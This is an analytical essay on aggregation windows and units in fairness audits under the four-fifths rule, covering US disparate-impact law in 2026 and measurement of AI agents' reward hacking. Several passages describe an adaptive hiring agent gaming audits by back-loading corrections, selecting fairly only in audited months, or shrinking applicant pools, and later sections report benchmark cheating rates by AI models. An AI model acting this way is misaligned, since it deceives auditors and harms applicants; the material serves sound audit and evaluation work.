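Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. Both fail the rule with a ratio of 0.67, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed for discriminating against men. Even the larger firm's gap is not significant at the 5% level, with a z of 1.6. If that firm's figures were the same every month for a year, it would pass all 12 monthly significance tests but fail a test on the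 whole year's data, with a z of 5.7.

The opposite problem arises when an employer has many applicants. Meier and colleagues consider a test that 70% of white applicants and 65% of Black applicants pass. If 320 people from each group take it, the difference has about a 23% chance of being significant. With ten times as many people, that chance is about 99%. The employer's conduct and the gap are the same in both cases, so under a rule based only on significance, liability would depend mainly on the size of the employer or the length of the window.

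The result of a significance test also depends on the unit. Meier and colleagues give an example in which 100 people from each group form 25 clusters of four, and everyone in a cluster gets the same result. The employer selects 60 people from one group and 40 from the other. The gap is 2.83 standard errors if we count people, which is highly significant, but only 1.41 if we count clusters (15 of 25 against 10 of 25), which is not significant. The cluster is the right unit because the employer made only 50 separate decisions. An adaptive agent's decisions can be clustered too. If a program draws a new cut-off at random each week, applicants in the same week face the same cut-off, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

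### Intervals and combined rules

A confidence interval for the ratio shows how large the gap is as well as how uncertain. For a ratio R = p_B/p_A, the usual approximate 95% interval runs from R/k to R × k, where

k = exp( 1.96 √( (1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B) ) ).

| Selection rates, A and B | Applicants per group | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 100 | 0.67 | 0.41 to 1.09 |
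| 30% and 20% | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| 50% and 48% | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.88 to 1.05 |
| 50% and 48% | 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

The first interval includes both 0.8 and 1, so we can't tell from the record whether there is a breach. The second is entirely below 0.8. The last excludes 1 but is far above 0.8, so the gap is probably real but small.

A confidence interval still describes only the average over its window. Suppose an agent selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B in the first half of a year, then 30% of A and 50% of B in the second. With 1,000 applicants per group in each half, the yearly ratio is 1.0 and its interval runs from 0.93 to 1.08. An auditor using the yearly figure would rule out a breach, although the agent failed in both halves with a ratio of 0.6.

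Under a combined rule, a regulator acts only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is significant. With 100 applicants per group and a true selection rate of 10% for both, adding the significance test cuts the false alarm rate from 59% to about 5%. But if the true rates are 10% and 7%, it also raises the share of breaches missed from 39% to 88%. A longer window reduces these misses if the agent's policy stays the same. A combined rule applied month by month therefore favours an agent with few decisions per month. Raghavan and Kim warn that firms may prefer small datasets for this reason.

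### A screen for practical size

Meier and colleagues defend the four-fifths rule by arguing that significance tests are unsatisfactory on their own, because hiring seldom meets their assumptions. The usual tests treat applicants as random draws from a population, but people hear about jobs from friends, respond to advertising and choose where to apply. Larger samples do not remove the error this causes. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* received 2.4 million replies to an election poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose with 43% of the vote, but he won with 62%. The rule's threshold is well below 1, which leaves room for moderate errors of this kind.

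For adaptive agents, the four-fifths margin can also offset some of the differences that arise when groups apply at different times. If a program selects both groups at the same rate in each month, and its lowest monthly rate is at least four fifths of its highest, the yearly ratio cannot fall below 0.8, however differently the two groups' applications are spread across the year. But if the rate drops from 50% one month to 10% the next, the pooled ratio falls below 0.8 when 59% of group A and 41% of group B apply in the first month and the rest apply in the second.

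The rule also had an administrative purpose. Watkins and Chen report that in 1978 the EEOC faced an estimated caseload of up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to set priorities. In 1979 the agencies explained that the rule was a means of keeping their attention on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. False alarms do less harm in such a screen because an investigation follows.

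This defence is persuasive for a record with many selections and a stable policy. It is weaker for short windows, where false-alarm rates are too high for a useful screen, and for processes that nearly everyone passes. In one case Meier and colleagues cite, 90% of Black clerks and 97% of white clerks passed a promotion test, and the courts did not consider the difference substantial. The ratio of pass rates was 0.93, but Black clerks failed three times as often as white clerks.

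### The ratio as a design target

A regulator applies the rule to decisions an employer has already made, but a developer can have a program find the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim also describe a less automated practice, in which developers test a finished model, remove the data that contribute to any significant gap, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes.

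Repeated testing can hide a breach of the four-fifths rule, just as monthly checks can produce a false one. Suppose every version of a model has a true selection rate of 40% for group A and 30% for group B, a ratio of 0.75, and the developer tests each version on a fresh sample of 100 people per group. Each version has about a 38% chance of passing with a measured ratio of at least 0.8. After five versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 90%, even though none is fairer than the first.

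Developers also choose the test data. Raghavan and Kim note that a firm can raise a group's measured selection rate by adding more qualified members of that group to the dataset. Even when the data are chosen honestly, the result applies only to people like those in the data, so a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.

Their deeper objection is that the ratio contains no information about whether decisions are correct. A program that selects people at random will pass, given enough data. Before deployment, a developer usually has records of how past employees performed, so Raghavan and Kim propose three further checks:

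- how accurate the predictions are overall
- whether they are equally accurate for each group
- whether people with the same score perform equally well whichever group they belong to

They would still keep the comparison of selection rates. It does not rely on past performance ratings, which may be biased, and it pushes developers to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps.

Watkins and Chen object to calling the ratio "disparate impact" because that is the name of a whole area of law in which a statistical gap is only the first step. They examined seven software products for measuring fairness and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied it to other metrics, such as false positive rates. The four products with public download counts had more than 600,000 downloads in total by February 2022, but more than half were for Fairlearn, the one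 product that suggested no threshold.

Watkins and Chen worry that the ratio will stop being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A firm that can easily certify compliance has less reason to find out why a gap exists. They acknowledge that they have no data on how the software affects the people it judges, so their concern rests on reasoning about incentives.

### Meeting the ratio in every audited window

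An agent that can track its running ratio can correct it before the window closes. Suppose an audit covers 100 applicants from each group, and the agent favours group A until it has to change to stay within the limit.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 80 from each group | 40 (50%) | 16 (20%) | 0.40, against B |
| Last 20 from each group | 0 (0%) | 16 (80%) | 0, against A |
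| Whole window | 40 (40%) | 32 (32%) | 0.80 |

The agent passes because the rule covers only ratios below four fifths, and will pass every audit if it repeats the pattern. Well-qualified members of group B lose out early in each window, and those of group A lose out late. If the standard is equal treatment of people who apply at the same time, this is a breach that the total does not show.

A program that intervenes only when a breach is imminent, as some fairness shields do, will bunch its corrections at the end of the window, even without any intention to deceive. An agent with exact knowledge of who would apply, selecting for the best recruits, would normally spread the correction over the whole window. An auditor can detect the bunching by dividing the window into shorter parts. The betting test of Chugg and colleagues would typically raise an alarm after a little over 30 pairs of applicants,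 long before the correction begins.

Selective audits create a simpler opportunity. Suppose auditors examine one month in each quarter, and training penalises the agent only for a low ratio in those months. The agent might select 50% of group A all year, and 40% of group B in audited months but 20% in the others. Every audit would show a ratio of 0.8, but the ratio for the year would be 0.53 if equal numbers applied each month. Auditors can remove this opportunity by choosing the months at random and announcing them only afterwards.

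An agent that influences who applies can also raise the ratio without hiring more people from group B. Suppose it selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.4. If it then shows its advertisements to fewer members of group B, so that only the 50 strongest apply, and still selects 20, group B's selection rate doubles to 40% and the ratio rises to 0.8. The guidelines cover a version of this in their exception for employers who discourage applicants. Once the smaller pool has become normal, the ratio is 0.8 in every window, so using shorter or randomly chosen windows will not reveal the change. To detect it, the auditor would have to compare the people who applied with those who could have applied.

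## How courts and regulators have drawn the boundaries

Both sides in a hiring dispute may accept the employer's records but disagree about which people to compare. One may compare the whole workforce with the local population, while the other compares the people who took a single test. American employment law partly settles which comparison counts and who has to produce it. In 2026 federal agencies began to withdraw the guidelines that govern many of these comparisons.

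Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has held that it also covers disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage one group more than others, whether or not the employer intended them to. The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule tell employers how to test for disparate impact. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel dated 9 June, concludes that the guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution.

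### A particular practice

Griggs v. Duke Power (1971) concerned a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Looking at applicants one at a time would have shown only that they all faced the same requirements. The Supreme Court looked at the results for groups and ruled against the company because the requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well.

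In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), the Supreme Court limited which group figures a plaintiff can rely on. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, workers in the canning jobs were mostly nonwhite, while employees in other jobs were mostly white. A court of appeals ruled that this contrast was enough to begin a disparate-impact case. The Supreme Court disagreed and required the workers to identify the specific hiring practices that caused the imbalance.

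The two comparisons can diverge widely, as some hypothetical figures show. Suppose 75% of a firm's production workers are nonwhite but only 10 of its 100 office staff are. If the firm filled the office jobs by hiring 90 of 360 white applicants and 10 of 40 nonwhite applicants, it hired a quarter of each group despite the gap between the workforces. The reverse can also happen. Suppose 40% of the staff are nonwhite in both kinds of job, but the firm filled its 100 office jobs by hiring 40 of 600 nonwhite applicants and 60 of 400 white applicants. The two workforces have the same share of nonwhite staff, but the firm hired about 7% of nonwhite applicants and 15% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.44.

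In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to reverse the part of Wards Cove that made plaintiffs disprove an employer's business justification, but it kept the requirement to identify a particular practice. At trial, the plaintiff must now first show that the practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

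An adaptive agent's impact ratio can depend on what counts as the practice. In the two-month hiring example, the program's ratio is 1.0 in each month if each month's cut-off is a separate practice, but if the practice is the rule that sets the cut-offs, the comparison has to cover both months and the ratio is 0.43. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not discuss software, and its limits on liability do not specify how long a period the statistics should cover.

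### Old hires and labour markets

A workforce total covers a very long window because it includes people the employer hired under policies it has since dropped. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 20 are from group B. It then adopts a fair policy under which 20% of new recruits are from group B, matching their share of applicants. If a tenth of the staff leave at random each year and the firm replaces them, group B will make up 3.8% of the workforce after one year and about 9% after five. A comparison of the workforce with the applicants would still show a large gap for many years after the policy that caused it had ended.

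Counting only recent recruits solves that problem, but the auditor still needs a benchmark. Suppose 24 of the firm's last 400 recruits are from group B, which makes up 5% of qualified people in the suburb where the firm is based and 20% in the wider region. The firm hired four more people from group B than expected under the suburban benchmark, but 56 fewer than expected under the regional one, a shortfall of seven standard errors. The employer may also have influenced the choice of benchmark, because if it advertises only in the suburb, most of its applicants will live there and the suburb will look like the natural labour market.

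### Who has to divide the total

The guidelines and the Office of Legal Counsel differ on who must break down a total. Under the guidelines, an employer whose overall selection process has an adverse impact must find out which part causes it. The employer must then validate that part, normally with a study showing that the procedure predicts or reflects job performance.

The Office considers this allocation unlawful because Title VII requires the plaintiff to prove what caused the disparity. In its view, plaintiffs must name the practice in their first filing and allege facts that make the causal link plausible. It also argues that, in practice, an employer cannot justify a practice that nobody has identified.

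That reason is convincing for a diploma requirement or a written exam, which applicants know about. It is weaker for a program that its maker retrains every month, because a rejected applicant does not know which version made the decision or how other people fared under it, while the maker may have a log of both. Applicants who have only the yearly totals may be able to show that one group got far fewer jobs, but not which version was responsible or whether the gap is a mix effect.

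Dividing the total can also change which group has a complaint. In the earlier reversal example, group B fares worse in the monthly figures and group A fares worse in the total. The Office maintains that disparate-impact law protects majority and minority groups equally, so members of either group could cite a ratio well below 0.8 from the same record.

### Combining windows without pooling them

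Statisticians can combine evidence from many months or sites without adding up the raw counts. In a stratified test, the analyst compares the groups within each window (or stratum) and then adds up the differences. In the best-known version, the Mantel-Haenszel test, the analyst calculates how many people from group B the employer would have selected in each window, on average, if it had drawn the same number of names at random from that window's applicants.

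Suppose mₜ people from group A and nₜ from group B apply in window t, Nₜ in all, and the employer selects sₜ of them, including oₜ from group B. The expected number from B is eₜ = nₜsₜ/Nₜ, and its variance is

vₜ = mₜnₜsₜ(Nₜ − sₜ) / (Nₜ²(Nₜ − 1)).

The test statistic is

Z = Σ(oₜ − eₜ) / √Σvₜ,

and values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. Here is the reversal example with four times as many applicants, so the program selects 50% of A and 35% of B in the first month, then 10% and 5%.

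| | B's share of applicants | Total selected | Expected from B | Selected from B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 320 of 400 | 152 | 121.6 | 112 | −9.6 |
| Month 2 | 80 of 400 | 36 | 7.2 | 4 | −3.2 |
| Stratified total | | 188 | 128.8 | 116 | −12.8 (Z = −2.8) |
| Pooled total | 400 of 800 | 188 | 94.0 | 116 | +22.0 (Z = +3.7) |

Both results are statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions. The stratified result describes how the program treated people who applied in the same month, while the pooled result compares what the two groups received over the whole period.

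A stratified test can also detect a gap by combining windows that are each too small to show a significant one. If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women every month, no single month's gap is significant, but a stratified test on 12 months gives a Z of 5.6. An employer therefore could not escape the test by dividing its record into short periods.

The main objection is that differences in opposite directions cancel. The earlier program selects 50 of 100 applicants from A and 20 of 100 from B in one month, then the reverse in the next. The differences are −15 and +15, so Z is zero, just as the pooled impact ratio is 1.0. But each month's gap is about 4.4 standard errors when tested separately. Analysts can guard against this cancellation by also squaring each month's gap, measured in standard errors, and adding the squares. The sum here is about 39, whereas two months of fair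 selection would produce a sum above 6 only about 5% of the time.

The test has two other limits that matter for adaptive agents. A month in which only one group applies contributes nothing to the result, however the program treated those applicants. The test also does not detect the harm if the program raises its cut-off because group B is applying, a limit shared by any comparison within months.

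### New York City's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits and uses the hiring tool as the unit of analysis. Auditors can combine records from several employers, which gives an employer with few applicants a more stable figure, but the employers may set different cut-offs and attract different applicants.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
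| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70, against B |
| Employer 2 | 30 of 300 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 0.70, against B |
| Both employers | 80 of 400 (20%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.95, against A |

In this invented example, the tool selects group B at only 70% of group A's rate for each employer, yet its combined ratio is close to 1. A Mantel-Haenszel test stratified by employer gives a Z of −2.7, so an auditor could combine the records and still detect the gap.

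Combining employers' records can also lead to a group being excluded from an audit, because auditors may omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose 30 of one employer's 300 applicants belong to a category. If the auditor adds 9,700 applicants to other employers and only 20 of them belong to it, the category falls to 0.5% of the data. The auditor can then omit it, even though it makes up 10% of the first employer's applicants.

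The records in an audit can also be old, since the city sets no limit on their age. If a vendor retrains its tool every month, an audit of three years of records averages over about 36 versions. The employer can rely on that audit for a year, during which the vendor may produce 12 more versions. The audit may then be a poor guide to the version screening applicants.

### Arguments over the 2026 opinion

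The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group. If unequal results alone could make an employer liable, the safest course would be to hire by quota, and the government would in effect be pressing employers to discriminate. It therefore reads Title VII as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Its opinion sets three limits on liability and treats all of them as essential:

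- A practice is lawful if it is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
- The plaintiff has to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The plaintiff has to identify an alternative that would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

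The first part of this argument has some support, because even a fair program can easily fail the four-fifths rule by chance in some month of the year. An employer that faced liability for every low ratio would have a strong reason to adjust its selections to keep the ratio up. But a longer window or a significance test removes most of those false alarms without changing what counts as job-related, and the guidelines already allow both in some circumstances.

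A gap alone also does not violate the guidelines, since an employer can defend a procedure by validating it. The Office argues that validation is too burdensome to be a real defence. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study showing that scores predict job performance, and 19 and 25 for the other two accepted kinds of study. A program that changes every month would add to that burden, because a study of one version may not hold for the next.

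In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. Burrows warns that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. On this view, the legal test should be whether a tool measures what the job requires. Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, raised a similar concern when the agency adopted an enforcement plan that ended its disparate-impact investigations. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, Kotagal pointed to the growing use of AI tools that may contain "inherent biases".

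The disagreement is partly about what Griggs decided. The trial court had found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation". The Office responds that the risk of intentional discrimination was still serious, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Office's reading is hard to apply to a learning program, which can come to disadvantage a group without anyone at the employer or the vendor wanting that or knowing about it. The program's results may therefore be poor evidence of anyone's intent. If courts adopted the Office's reading, employers would seldom be liable for such a program unless it served no plausible business purpose.

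### Correcting the ratio part-way through

An employer that notices a low ratio may want to correct it before the window closes, but the correction can itself break the law. New Haven's fire department gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, then discarded the results because it risked a disparate-impact claim. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, because the department could not show a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable.

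An employer that adjusts its program after every bad month could easily fail that standard, because it would often be reacting to a difference that chance could explain.

Fairness shields raise the problem more directly, since they take a person's group as an input and overrule some decisions to keep the groups' rates close together. If the groups are racial and the decisions concern jobs, overruling one is itself a decision based on race. The Office goes further and treats even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of the statutory test, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an alternative with less impact. An employer that adopts the alternative because it has less impact has changed its practice in order to change the racial result.

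### Where the guidelines stand

The Office of Legal Counsel wrote its opinion at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that on 30 June, three weeks after the opinion was published, the EEOC withdrew two other documents that were nearly 40 years old. It also reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

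The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives the effective date as 31 July and predicts little practical effect on private employers. Federal agencies still have to use job-related, professionally developed procedures based on a sound job analysis. OPM issued the change as an interim final rule, with 60 days for comments before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalise it.

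The Labor Department followed in August by repealing the rules that had required federal contractors to prepare affirmative action plans based on race and sex. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* lists Part 60-3 of the federal code among the repealed rules, effective 26 October. That part contained the department's copy of the guidelines, and HR Daily Advisor notes that none of the department's other regulations included them.

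The EEOC's copy of the guidelines matters most to private employers. The agency has sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC has split the work into two rulemakings. The first would rescind the interpretive part, which tells employers how to justify a procedure that has an adverse impact. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC had not issued one at the time of that report. The EEOC says this rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

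### What still binds employers

Title VII's disparate-impact provisions remain in force, and only Congress or the courts can change that. As Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still be liable. The firm expects defendants to use the department's arguments in future cases. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their results, since the liability would outlast the guidelines.

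The opinion does not address disparate impact in age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute. It also accepts that statistics can help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination when plaintiffs combine them with other evidence, such as people's accounts of how the employer treated them.

If the EEOC completes the rescission, employers will lose the federal text that addresses aggregation most directly, including its provisions on longer periods and on the result of the whole process. The statute's three-step test sets no numerical threshold or time period. Plaintiffs and employers would have to argue about the window in each case, and a judge could choose one after both sides had seen the results under each.

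Outsiders may also have less data. The EEOC has proposed to stop collecting yearly reports on the race and sex of employers' workforces, which Seyfarth calls the government's most comprehensive source of such information. The reports are a limited guide to hiring because workforce totals include old hires and don't show who applied. But one person interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* found the proposal ironic, because the figures can help either side in a lawsuit.

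Some states and cities have their own reporting rules. Illinois requires companies with at least 100 employees to submit demographic and pay data, and Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* also lists California, Minnesota, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York City as requiring some form of reporting. New York City's rule on hiring tools defines the impact ratio itself, so the annual audits do not depend on the federal guidelines. Experts in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to continue both their adverse-impact analyses and their validation studies.

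## Experiments on agents that learn

Experimenters can set the task, log every step and start again with fresh learners, whereas courts and auditors have to reconstruct an agent's conduct from whatever records its owner kept. Experimenters can therefore score the same behaviour by step, by run and by task. Psychologists were the first to misinterpret such scores, when they averaged the progress of many animals and took the result to show how one animal learns.

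### Averaged learning curves

A forward learning curve shows how often a group of learners responds correctly in each successive block of trials. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, describes these curves as ubiquitous, including in its own research group's publications on humans, monkeys and pigeons. In the 1950s the psychologist William Estes warned that infinitely many different sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, so the mean generally cannot show how any individual learned.

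Ten hypothetical rats choose between two doors. Each rat guesses, and is right half the time, until it discovers the rule. From then on it is right 90% of the time. The first rat discovers the rule after 10 trials, the second after 20, and the last after 100.

| Trials | Rats that know the rule | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 50% |
| 21–30 | 2 | 58% |
| 51–60 | 5 | 70% |
| 81–90 | 8 | 82% |
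| 101–110 | 10 | 90% |

The average climbs steadily for 100 trials, although no rat ever has a 70% chance of success. Ten rats that all improved gradually, by four percentage points every ten trials, would produce the same averages. The individual scores would differ. In trials 51 to 60, every gradual learner would get about seven right, while half of the sudden learners would get about five and the other half about nine.

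The difference matters when the curve shows how often copies of a program, rather than rats, break a rule. An average violation rate of 50% could mean that every copy has become unreliable, or that half of them now always break the rule while the rest still always obey it. In the second case, the operator can find the bad copies and switch them off.

Real animals often change quickly. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* gives a separate learning curve for each of 20 rodents. Ten first improved in the first session and the other ten in the second. Most changes took 10 to 20 trials, and some happened almost from one trial to the next. The researchers used a 19-trial window to estimate each curve. A plain moving average of that length spreads an instant jump over 19 trials, so some changes may have been faster than they look. Several animals also got worse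 for a while within a session, which a group average would tend to hide.

According to *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, the psychologist Krechevsky argued in the 1930s that researchers should study animals individually. Most of the field instead moved towards faster experiments on many small animals, and averaging across the animals helped create the impression that this kind of learning is slow and gradual.

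Not every learner improves suddenly, though. In *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing*, the researchers sorted eight people by the shape of their learning curves, which they judged by eye. Four improved steadily, two or three suddenly, and one not at all. Because individual curves are noisy, Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, treat the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off between two risks.

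A group average can still show a jump if the experimenter aligns the learners by the trial on which each one switched. But finding that trial in noisy data can easily create a false jump. Suppose the experimenter places the switch at the start of a learner's first run of ten correct answers. Those ten answers are correct by definition, and the answer just before them is wrong, or the run would have started sooner. Even an animal that learned nothing would seem to jump from 0% to 100% correct. If chance affects each trial independently, the experimenter can avoid this by using the odd-numbered trials to find the switch and the even-numbered ones to measure its size.

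### Cheating rates by task

Most of the recent AI experiments that bear on windows and units count reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check without properly doing the task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, cites a typical headline figure from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 hacked the reward in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) across two task suites combined.

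That total doesn't show how the 18 hacks were distributed between the two suites. They could be spread evenly, or one suite could have supplied 60 of the runs and all 18 hacks, in which case the rate would be 30% there and zero in the other 729 runs. A customer whose work resembled that suite would need to know about the 30% rate.

Rates this low also depend heavily on the judge used to identify hacks. When METR used GPT-5 as a judge, it missed 16.7% of true hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. With 18 hacks in 789 runs, a judge with those error rates would flag about 15 real hacks and 35 honest runs. *EvilGenie* reports the same miss rate for GPT-5 but a false alarm rate of only 1%, perhaps because its tasks are simpler.

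*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Across all models, more than half the runs involved reward hacking, but the rate varied widely by task. It was 82.5% on an entity-overlap task, 72.5% where the planted shortcut was near-duplicate data, and 16.3% on a classification task with no real signal. The overall rate therefore depends on how many runs each task gets.

An average over models can also hide opposite effects in individual models. Half of the *BAITBENCH* runs included an instruction not to rely on strategies that would fail on new data. The instruction lowered the average hacking rate by 6.2 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with it.

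In some runs, the agent does so little that it has no real chance to misbehave. With the model Kimi K2.5, 99 of 178 runs produced no experiments. Of the other 79 runs, 37 (46.8%) involved hacking. If none of the inactive runs involved hacking, the rate over all 178 would be 21%. The 46.8% rate is the better guide to what the model does when it works on a task, while the 21% rate is the better guide to what happens when a user starts a run.

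*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against pooling such cases into one rate. It recommends that evaluators report the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, how they identified hacks, whether the agent could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole.

### Several rates from one benchmark

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 AI models on 23 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. Each puzzle contains a hidden string of text that the agent is supposed to obtain by exploiting a software weakness. The researchers counted it as cheating if the agent looked up a published solution or searched the testing system for the answer. In 506 runs, the agents received no instruction about cheating.

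| Unit | Cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a pass with cheating | 78 of 506 | 15.4% |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 167 of 506 | 33.0% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 37.1% |
| Models that attempted to cheat at least once | 21 of 22 | 95% |

Two earlier audits of Cybench had found much less cheating. One, by a US government centre, found it in about 0.3% of logs, and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. The 37.1% is comparable only with the second figure. The share of logs, which is comparable with the first, is 33.0% if failed attempts count and 15.4% if they don't. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the large gaps partly to their broader definition of cheating and partly to having given the models no warning, whereas other evaluations may have included one by default.

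The unit can also change which model looks worse. GPT-5.4 cheated in 8 of its 10 passes, while Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19, so GPT-5.4 has the higher rate per pass. But Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat in 15 of its 23 runs and GPT-5.4 in 13.

The researchers repeated the test with a mild instruction against cheating and again with a severe one. Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65% to 9% and then to zero. Qwen3 Coder Next's was 17% each time. Averaged over the three conditions, Opus 4.8 is the more frequent cheat, at 25%, yet an operator who always used the severe instruction would have seen it cheat in none of 23 runs and Qwen3 Coder Next in four. (A gap of four runs in 23 could still be luck.)

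Cheating also makes it hard to measure ability. The models passed 41.5% of the baseline runs, but only 26.1% of the runs were clean passes. The lower figure counts every cheated run as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those puzzles honestly. Excluding the cheated runs gives 132 clean passes in 339 runs, or 38.9%, which is probably too high if models cheat more on puzzles they cannot solve. Under the severe instruction, which cut attempted cheating to 8.5% of runs, 34.4% of all runs were clean passes. This lies between 26.1% and 38.9%, as one would expect if the first is too low and the second too high, but the instruction may also have changed how hard the models tried.

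### What an average over 25 scenarios conceals

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on AI models. It gives a reward-hacking rate for each of 20 models, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

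Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios. That cannot be right, because a single scenario is 4% of the total. The 0.8% is an average of rates per run, and it does not show how many scenarios contained any cheating. The three imaginary agents below would all score 4% in a test with five runs of each scenario.

| Where the agent cheats | Average rate | Expected scenarios with at least one cheat in five runs |
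|---|---|---|
| In 4% of runs of every scenario | 4% | 4.6 of 25 |
| In 20% of runs of five scenarios | 4% | 3.4 of 25 |
| In every run of one scenario | 4% | 1 of 25 |

The first agent poses a small risk in every kind of job. The third is perfectly reliable in 24 kinds of job and always cheats in the 25th. An operator can prevent the third agent's cheating by not giving it that kind of job, but can't reduce the first agent's risk this way.

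The difference shows up in repeated runs. If an agent cheats in a share r of the runs of some task, the chance that k independent runs are all clean is (1 − r)ᵏ. For the first agent, this chance falls from 96% for one run to 82% for five and 36% for 25. For the third, the average over the scenarios stays at 96% however many runs there are. A buyer who needs the same job done correctly every day should care more about the chance that many runs are all clean than about the chance that one is. Gray Swan's design allows this calculation because, according to Faisal, it repeats every variant of a scenario five times.

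Repeating the runs makes each scenario's rate more precise but gives no information about scenarios outside the test. If an evaluator treats the 25 scenarios as a random sample of the jobs an agent might do, the usual 95% margin of error around the third agent's 4% average is about eight points, and a thousand more runs of the same scenarios would not reduce it. Gray Swan's actual interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so that model's score is hard to tell apart from Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%.

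The average also weights every scenario equally. Gray Swan publishes the results by environment, so a company that mostly uses agents for one kind of work can reweight them to get a more relevant average.

### From steps to runs

A long run gives an agent many chances to break a rule. If it breaks the rule with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of a clean step is 1 − p and the chance of n clean steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one violation in the run is therefore

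1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The agents in the Cybench experiment called their tools about 56 times per run. At a violation rate of 1% per call, the formula gives at least one violation in 43% of runs. It would be accurate to describe such an agent as 99% compliant or as breaking the rules in almost half its runs.

The formula fails when violations cluster. In the table below, the average rate is 1% per step in every column.

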